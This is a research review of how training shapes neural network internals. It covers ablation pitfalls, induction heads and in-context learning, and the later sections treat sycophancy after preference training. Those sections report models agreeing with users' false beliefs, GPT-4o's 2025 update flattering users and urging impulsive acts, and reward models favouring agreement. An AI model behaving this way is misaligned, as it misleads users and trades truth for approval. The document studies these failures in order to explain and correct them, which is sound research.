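Ablation can make an important structure look useless. If ten neurons carry the same information, removing one changes little because nine remain, as Leavitt and Morcos point out. They also cite earlier experiments in which ablating a selective unit reduced accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

The reverse error can occur when other parts of a network have adapted to a leftover structure. Suppose an old structure adds 5 to some internal signal and a later one has learned to subtract 5. Together they contribute nothing, but disabling only the older one leaves the signal off by 5 and may wreck the output. Chen and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation as a possibility. Ablation also puts the remaining layers in a state they never encountered in training, so the resulting errors may be poor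 evidence of what the missing part did.

Even a clean ablation shows only whether a finished model needs the structure now, not whether the model needed it to learn. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) took heads that normally attend from verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to a distracting noun instead. The models' predictions still agreed with the subject more than with the distractor, so grammatical information must also reach the output by other routes. This finding is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result if the heads help a model acquire grammar and other parts later take over, but it is equally compatible with several parts carrying the same grammatical information from the start.

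Repeating an intervention across checkpoints would help to separate those possibilities. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this for words with several meanings, using models from the Pythia family, whose developers released many intermediate checkpoints. It ablates heads whose attention to the disambiguating word grew as the model improved, and compares them with heads in the same layer whose attention did not grow. It tested two heads in the smallest model, but by the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

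Such reorganisation may be common. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. The ability appears early and at first depends on a diffuse set of neurons. The mechanism keeps changing after performance has stabilised. In the one-billion-parameter model, two heads control agreement early on, but a different head controls it later. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint would find that later head and could easily mistake it for the structure the model used when it first learned agreement.

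Researchers can also transplant part of a model instead of removing it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) takes attention patterns from a checkpoint that has just gained an ability and imposes them on the preceding checkpoint. In its three tasks, the patterns alone recovered the gain in performance, and transplanting more heads had a stronger effect. This makes it more plausible that a change in attention can produce a sudden improvement like BERT's, but it does not explain why training produced those patterns.

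### The case for studying training, and its opponents

Saphra's essay makes the most general version of this argument. She uses the term "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine a model's final state without considering how it developed. Like Gould and Lewontin, she objects to inventing a purpose for any pattern found in the finished model. She recommends running the same analysis on several checkpoints, early and late in training, before deciding what the pattern is for.

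She describes how this mattered in her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with different random seeds, and these fell into clusters that generalised differently. The training runs seemed to have become trapped in distinct solutions, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Only the checkpoints could distinguish between these explanations. They showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others moved to the better cluster.

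Saphra also concedes that some functions are evident without knowing their history. People knew that eyes see long before anyone understood evolution, and a finished model is enough to establish that a neuron activates when some property is present or that certain information remains accessible. Saphra further concedes that causal claims require interventions as well as observations of training. For example, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares attention before and after a delayed improvement on five grammatical tests. Such a comparison can show what changed alongside grammar, but not that the change caused the improvement.

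In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, extend the argument to AI research as a whole. They object to the habit of correcting unwanted behaviour after training instead of asking why it developed. They want a theory that would let developers predict a model's properties before or during a training run, intervene when a run goes wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Developers can already forecast a model's loss from its size and computing budget, and Biderman and colleagues hope to extend such forecasts to abilities, biases and safety. They cite both the selective neurons and the grammar heads as evidence.

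The paper answers four opposing views. One is that nobody needs a theory if testing and repair keep producing better systems. Biderman and colleagues accept that these methods work but reply that testing and repair give little warning of failures and limited guidance at the next scale. Another view is that neural networks are too complex, or training too random, for useful laws. The paper cites thermodynamics and genetics, which describe random processes statistically, and accepts that theories of AI may be approximate and limited to particular domains.

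Others expect AI systems to do the research and see no need for people to understand the results as long as the models improve. Biderman and colleagues reply that this would speed up iteration on systems whose failures remain poorly understood. Some safety researchers argue that deployed models need protection now, before a science of training is developed. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term safeguards are often necessary, but they blame the habit of fixing things afterwards for recurring failures, such as prompts that bypass a model's restrictions.

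The class-selective neurons and grammar-tracking heads show that training history can overturn an explanation based on a finished model, which is the paper's scientific claim. They give much less support to its practical claim. BERT's benefit from brief suppression disappeared in longer runs, and the clearest improvement, a two-point gain in ResNet18's accuracy, came from a constant penalty that Leavitt and Morcos devised without studying when selectivity arises. Neither case involved removing a harmful behaviour.

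Some researchers also lack the compute or model access to follow the advice. Checking a few released checkpoints takes little compute, but the decisive experiments here required retraining networks with a different loss, often with several seeds. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely give outsiders intermediate checkpoints of their proprietary models, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

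## Induction heads and learning from context

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Biderman and colleagues call them arguably the most studied mechanism in large language models. They form so early in pretraining that researchers can retrain a model past that point without completing a full run. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that these heads might produce most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Later experiments have supported this proposal for copying but weakened the case for it on tasks that copying cannot solve.

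### How an induction head works

Suppose a passage contains the tokens "lamp river seven lamp" and the model has to predict the next one. Two heads in different layers together produce the prediction "river":

1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "river" now carries the information that "lamp" preceded it.
2. At the second "lamp", the induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. The match is at "river", so most of the head's attention goes there.
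3. The induction head raises the probability of the token it attends to, which is "river".

Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. The mechanism normally takes two layers, because the induction head uses information from a head in an earlier layer.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define the heads by their behaviour on random tokens that repeat, where memorised phrases are of no use. An induction head must attend to the token that followed last time (*prefix matching*) and must make that token more likely (*copying*). For a random sequence of $s$ tokens followed by a second copy of itself, a common measure of prefix matching is

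$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the second copy of token $i$ to the first copy of token $i+1$. A score of 1 means that all the attention goes to the right place.

### Two measures of learning from context

*In-context learning* means using information in the prompt to make better predictions, without any change to the model's parameters. One measure is *few-shot accuracy*, which is how often the model continues correctly after a few solved examples. For the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the correct continuation is "Cairo".

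Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure. Text is usually easier to predict when more of it is available, so they compared a model's average loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Later papers call this gap the *token-loss difference*. A gap of 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) means the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

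A model can do well on this second measure by repeating names and phrases that recur in a document, even if it can't produce "Cairo" when given "Egypt". Much of the later disagreement comes from this difference between the measures.

### The original case for a link

Olsson and colleagues analysed checkpoints of 34 models, from one-layer networks to one with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither the abrupt rise nor the bump.

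The researchers also looked at individual predictions in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the window, the model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect this mistake from a model that copies what came after a word earlier in the text.

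To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by matching a query from the current position against a *key* at each earlier position. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend a position's key with the key of the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. The blended key contains information about the previous token, so a single layer can carry out induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The paper also raises an alternative explanation, that the window might be when a network learns to combine its layers in general, which would help other mechanisms as well as induction heads. The one-layer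 result weakens this explanation, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first.

Finally, they ablated heads one at a time. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Most language models also contain *MLP layers*, which process each position separately, and there the researchers considered the ablations only suggestive. They had no ablations for their large models, and only about 15 checkpoints for each of these, compared with 200 for each small one. Their own summary grades the strongest evidence for each claim:

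| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues found that, after the window, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. Large models are far better at few-shot tasks, so the score must miss much of what people usually mean by in-context learning. They also found that the large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage, before the measurement starts.

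The case for a link contains three separate claims. The first is that a finished model uses induction heads to learn from context, which ablation can test. The second is that a model needs the heads to develop this ability. The smeared-key experiment bears on this claim, although it made the heads easier to form rather than preventing them from forming. The third is that training favoured the heads because of the ability. None of the 2022 experiments tested this, since when two changes occur together, one or both may lower the loss.

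### Which heads a finished model uses

Later ablations confirm that induction heads matter for copying and similar tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all the induction heads in three models while they predicted synthetic sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models and dropped sharply in the 3-billion-parameter model, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Results for single heads are less consistent. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled only the strongest induction head in several small open models. This significantly reduced performance on a copying task in some of them, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the MLP block in the same layer reduced performance as much or more.

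*Function-vector heads* are a strong alternative to induction heads as an explanation of how models perform few-shot tasks. Their output represents the task itself, such as "give the capital". Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* To find function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, insert this average into a prompt whose examples have scrambled answers, and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes.

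Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They ranked the heads in each model by induction score and by function-vector score, then compared the top 2% on each list. The lists had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores were still correlated, since function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads.

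This correlation poses the same problem that Lande and Arnold faced with linked traits in animals. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment, sparing any head that ranked in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially across 19 tasks.

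Sparing the heads with both properties might hide a contribution they make through induction. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurt performance, so induction cannot explain the whole effect.

The pattern was reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Both papers can be right about finished models because they measured different abilities.

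In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it verbatim. The concept-level heads were responsible for tasks such as translating a word. Olsson and colleagues had earlier found a head in their largest model that attended to matching words across English, French and German, and they counted it as an induction head. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, so it may have been closer to a concept-level head.

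### Whether the ability needs the heads in order to develop

Function-vector heads could still depend on induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did.

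One explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. Another is that some heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads out. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation but call it a conjecture. They propose that researchers remove induction heads during training to see what still develops.

In a closely related experiment, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) changed the loss so that copying no longer lowered it, rather than removing any heads. When a pair of neighbouring tokens recurred in a passage, their method, HAPAX, left the prediction of the second token out of the loss. After one "Mrs Dursley", for example, predicting "Dursley" after the next "Mrs" didn't lower the loss. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way on 41.7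 billion tokens, and an ordinary model on the same data.

The intervention greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, while the HAPAX model did so 13.3% of the time. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so having fewer training targets did not cause the drop. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads rose suddenly to a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Only one head reached that score under HAPAX, and it took about 1,800 steps.

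The researchers then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks like the capitals example, which call for an answer that the model has to produce from its own knowledge. In tasks with few possible answers, however, the correct one often appears among the examples anyway. They therefore also ran a version in which no example had the same answer as the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Tasks | Ordinary model, standard examples | HAPAX, standard examples | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
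|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX clearly did not destroy the ability, but its lead in the last two columns overstates the benefit. When no example contains the right answer, copying from the examples is always wrong, so this version puts a model that copies at a disadvantage, just as the standard version helps it. The linguistic and translation tasks give the cleanest comparison because scores on the two versions are almost the same. HAPAX did better on both kinds of task, though both models had very low translation accuracy.

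Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX and still mattered for these tasks. This is evidence against the idea that they can arise only from a large, sudden increase in induction heads. It doesn't show that a model can do without induction heads entirely, since one strong induction head remained and might be enough. The main comparison used a single random seed, but trends were similar in two further seeds, trained with different hardware and numerical precision, and in a run with 2.8 billion parameters.

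More demanding kinds of in-context learning can appear much later than induction heads. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested public checkpoints from several series of open models. They designed a task in which copying and following instructions give different answers, rather than repeating the 2022 test of induction heads. One prompt defines endings for made-up words: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows that one big *zud* is "zud-or-um", then asks for many big *wugs*. Copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak".

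Yang and colleagues blocked attention to different parts of the prompt to find out which part controlled the answer. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the ending in the nearest example had the most influence. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" became more influential than that ending. The model did no better than chance at choosing among four possible answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the right form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. Olsson and colleagues' window closed at about 5 billion tokens, though in different models. Eleven of the sixteen series of checkpoints that Yang and colleagues studied never passed their accuracy criterion.

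They also tested whether copying was preventing the better strategy from developing. They continued training a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that almost eliminated attention to the misleading ending in ten heads that favoured the copied answer. The model still never wrote the correct form. Practice documents that defined endings and then prompted the model for them did produce the correct form in a larger model. So suppressing copying neither destroys the few-shot ability that Şahin and colleagues tested nor creates the more demanding ability tested here.

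### What lowered the loss

Copying alone can explain why gradient descent would strengthen induction heads. Nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' data completed a pair that had already occurred in the same passage, so a head that copies can lower the loss on many of them. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model with randomly ignored tokens.

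However, that gap exaggerates the value of copying. HAPAX ignores the cases where copying would have been right but keeps those where a token recurs and is followed by something new. Copying therefore becomes harmful instead of useful, and the model learns to avoid it. This would explain why six of the ten strongest prefix-matching heads under HAPAX lowered the probability of the repeated token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

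*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the reward for copying and giving the model another way to earn it. The researchers added a separate copying module to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied better than ordinary ones, but in a test with 128-token sequences they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models. If training had favoured induction heads mainly for few-shot learning, having the module do their copying should have made little difference to their number. The module might also help with some few-shot tasks, so measuring performance on those tasks separately would make the result more convincing.

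The token-loss difference fits the same explanation. It jumped in the ordinary model, as it had in 2022, but got worse over training under HAPAX. When Şahin and colleagues measured it only at positions where copying could not supply the right token, the ordinary model showed no jump, and the two models performed about equally.

Whether training selected the heads for in-context learning therefore depends on how in-context learning is defined. If it means that loss falls as the passage gets longer, copying is a form of it, and training did favour the heads for copying. If it means solving new tasks from examples, the evidence suggests that copying was the trait that lowered the loss and that few-shot ability developed largely by other means. Biderman and colleagues present induction heads as a success story for studying training, and argue that confirming an association throughout training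 and across settings should give us confidence in it. This is reasonable for copying, but the association with few-shot ability did not hold under HAPAX.

Copying may not account for all prefix matching. Previous-token heads also help with other tasks, such as assembling words from fragments, and their output could push later heads towards induction before training rewards it. To test this, Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads, taken from step 5,000, into an untrained network. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest at the end of normal training. Random starting values may therefore influence which heads become induction heads, but the score remained far below the 0.8 that training produces.

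Training can also stop favouring the use of context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and one to identify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the image to identify, so the network could find the label in the prompt. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise it. To find out which method a network used, the researchers assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random within each test prompt, so memorised labels didn't help.

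Accuracy on this test rose well above chance (50%), then declined while the training loss kept falling. The model gradually came to rely on memorised labels instead of the context. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, whereas most of Singh and colleagues' runs lasted 50 million. The two methods seem to compete for the network's capacity, since accuracy declined more slowly in wider networks. Adding a penalty on large parameters appeared to prevent the decline altogether, even though the data still allowed both methods.

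Singh and colleagues suspect that induction heads carried out the lookup, but they measured only the ability. They did not test large language models, and they suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay any decline. Developers increasingly train small language models for far longer than they used to, so researchers could look for the same decline by giving successive checkpoints of these models a task with randomly reassigned labels.

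## Sycophancy after training on human preferences

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat when someone stops exercising, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. The correct answer is no. A model that confirms the guess shows *sycophancy*, which in its narrow sense means agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues, who give this example, exclude mistakes the model would make without a hint from the user, since those show only that it lacks the knowledge.

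Other researchers use "sycophancy" for several related behaviours. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, agree with the user's politics, overpraise their work, or take their side in a quarrel. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, because a good assistant should also confirm true claims. Training might have favoured one of these behaviours and not the rest, so researchers who claim that training selected for sycophancy have to say which behaviour they mean.

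### Why researchers suspected the raters

In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed that dialogue models echo their users' stated views. In the test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. Shapira and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that sycophancy increases with model size.

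*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether raters' choices could cause sycophancy. As Shapira and colleagues report, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Lande and Arnold introduced this kind of control for animals. The result suggests that raters rewarded agreement itself, although the control covers only the qualities that were measured. Sharma and colleagues also found that, during reinforcement learning, a model with 52 billion parameters increasingly adjusted its feedback and factual answers to suit the user, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

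Later measurements make the raters' preference for validating answers look weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how validating the answers were in three public datasets of human choices. Raters chose the more validating answer of a pair more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, but ties were the most common result in all three. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 in Community Alignment.

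Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are true, and still teach a model to associate agreement itself with reward. The model would then also agree with users who are wrong.

They also tested whether a reward can produce the behaviour. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with *GRPO*, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Another language model scored the answers using written criteria that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy or supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the criteria that emphasised the value. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement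 in some cases and lowered it in others. A reward can therefore select for sycophancy, but the experiment does not show how often ordinary rewards do.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which OpenAI had not intended.

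OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). In a second, more specific explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

If OpenAI's explanation is right, training selected for a trait the developers did not want. But the explanation is the company's own reconstruction of a single update. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its training procedure, which also includes fine-tuning on ideal responses, so the sycophancy could have had a source other than the reward. Repeating the training run without the thumbs signal, and with nothing else changed, would isolate that signal's effect.

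### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked whether models were already sycophantic before preference training. They studied three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training, and gave every checkpoint three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second is Perez and colleagues' opinion test. The third measures social sycophancy, such as validating a user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise when giving advice. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

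| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objection | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objection | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
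| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The large increases came earlier, when fine-tuning taught the models to imitate example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples may be more responsible for the sycophancy than raters' preferences.

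The base scores warrant some caution because base models often ramble and the researchers had to discard incoherent output. These developers also used DPO or a related method, which trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The results are therefore evidence against a general claim that preference training creates sycophancy, but they don't establish what happened to GPT-4o.

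The last training stage for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 was reinforcement learning that rewarded outputs a program could verify, such as correct answers. OLMo 3's opinion score rose from 81.8 to 93.5 during this stage, even though no raters were involved.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Shapira and colleagues set out to predict when optimising a reward will increase sycophancy. Their covariance rule is the weak-optimisation case of an exact result. For one prompt that contains a false belief,

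$$\text{change in share of agreeing answers} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share of the base model's answers that agree with the user. For each answer, take $e^{\beta r}$, the exponential of its reward times the optimisation strength. Then $m_1$ is the average of this quantity over agreeing answers, $m_0$ its average over the others, and $Z$ its average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$.

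When optimisation is weak, this reduces to comparing average rewards, as in the covariance rule. Sycophancy then grows if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the other one is excellent and earns 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimisation favours agreement. At $\beta = 1$, however, $m_1$ is 2.7 and $m_0$ is 15.7, so optimisation favours correction because of the few excellent answers.

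Best-of-N sampling follows a similar formula, without the assumption that training reaches its ideal solution. The change in agreement is

$$N \times \mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than this one. As $N$ grows, only answers near the top of the ranking keep much weight, so the result depends on whether agreement is common among the very best-scoring answers.

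As in the covariance rule, the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when the base model never varies, for example if it always tells users that muscle can't turn into fat, so selection has no effect. The factor is 0.25 if the model agrees in half of its answers and about 0.01 if it agrees in 1%, so the same difference in reward has roughly a twenty-fifth of the effect in the second case. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where a model assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user thinks.

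The same factor is also zero if the model always agrees, so the reward cannot remove sycophancy in that case either. After fine-tuning, SmolLM3 already sided with the user on 91.8% of opinion questions, so preference training could not raise the score much.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

The standard way to turn raters' choices into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

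$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters choose one answer over another 60% of the time, its reward is higher by the log-odds of that choice, $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. To measure the bias towards agreement, Shapira and colleagues take pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds of choosing the agreeing one. If the raters' choices fit the model and data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the agreeing and correcting answers.

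Even if raters usually prefer agreement, a reward model can score it lower on average, because a rare strong rejection can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeing answers with a correction. They choose nine of the answers 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

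Raters' real choices may not fit the model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average bias favours agreement but the best-fitting reward favours correction. They also prove that the reward favours the same side as the bias as long as the bias is large compared with the reward model's error on these pairs.

They offer two reasons why raters might have the bias. A rater may like an answer that sounds supportive even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the misconception and reward the answer that agrees with it. In the second case, they conjecture, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena fits this, since its users vote on answers to their own prompts and it had the large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers only imagine that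 they wrote the request, had a larger difference overall, and the datasets also differ in content and instructions. Having the prompt's author and a stranger judge the same answers could test the conjecture.

### A penalty for agreement

The theory also yields a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the ordinary result of RLHF that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that subtracting a penalty from the reward of each agreeing answer produces it:

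$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

If every agreeing answer earned a reward of 1 and every correction earned 0.4, the penalty $\lambda$ would be 0.6. Both would then earn 0.4, so their shares would not change. A separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so the researchers also derive a single value that keeps the average down.

They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement signal during best-of-N sampling. Training with the penalty would also require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. Even a perfect penalty would only prevent an increase, so any sycophancy from fine-tuning would remain.

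The penalty formula cancels the whole difference in reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, including any part that comes from a warmer tone or a more confident style. A successful penalty therefore would not prove that agreement itself was rewarded.

### Predicting the direction of change

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 corrections by instructing it to put accuracy first. The reward models then scored the answers.

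The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, which is often enough to matter. Larger reward models did this no less often.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N sampling to another model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and decreased where it favoured correction. This confirms that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers can predict how selection acts on another model's spontaneous answers. But the researchers used the same reward model to group the prompts and to select the answers, so the experiment does not test whether the theory describes training.

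Researchers found that a version of a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than a fine-tuned version. This fits the theory that training selected for sycophancy, but comparing two checkpoints cannot show which feature of the reward was responsible.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions also create a confound. An answer written to support the user may be more encouraging, more assertive or longer than one written to correct them, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The reward gap could therefore come partly from style. Editing each answer so that only its verdict changes would separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of style.

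### The Price equation for post-training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from what happened to the answers instead of from the reward. Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in an answer, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ over the old model's answers is 1, because probabilities must still add up to one. Weighting the old answers by $\omega$ gives the new average of the trait, so the change is

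$$E[\omega s] - E[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This holds when each answer keeps its trait. If the trait is an activation inside the model, the same text may produce a different value after the update, which adds a term:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait. This is the Price equation. Its *selection* term covers changes in how often the model produces each answer, and its *transmission* term covers changes in the trait within the same answer.

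Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but the redistribution of probability changes its level. Their definition is wider than the one used so far because it includes traits that help to earn the reward. In their opening example, they describe the widowbird's long tail as a trait that merely accompanies fitness. But they also report Andersson's tail-lengthening experiment, which is evidence of selection for long tails by Sober's definition.

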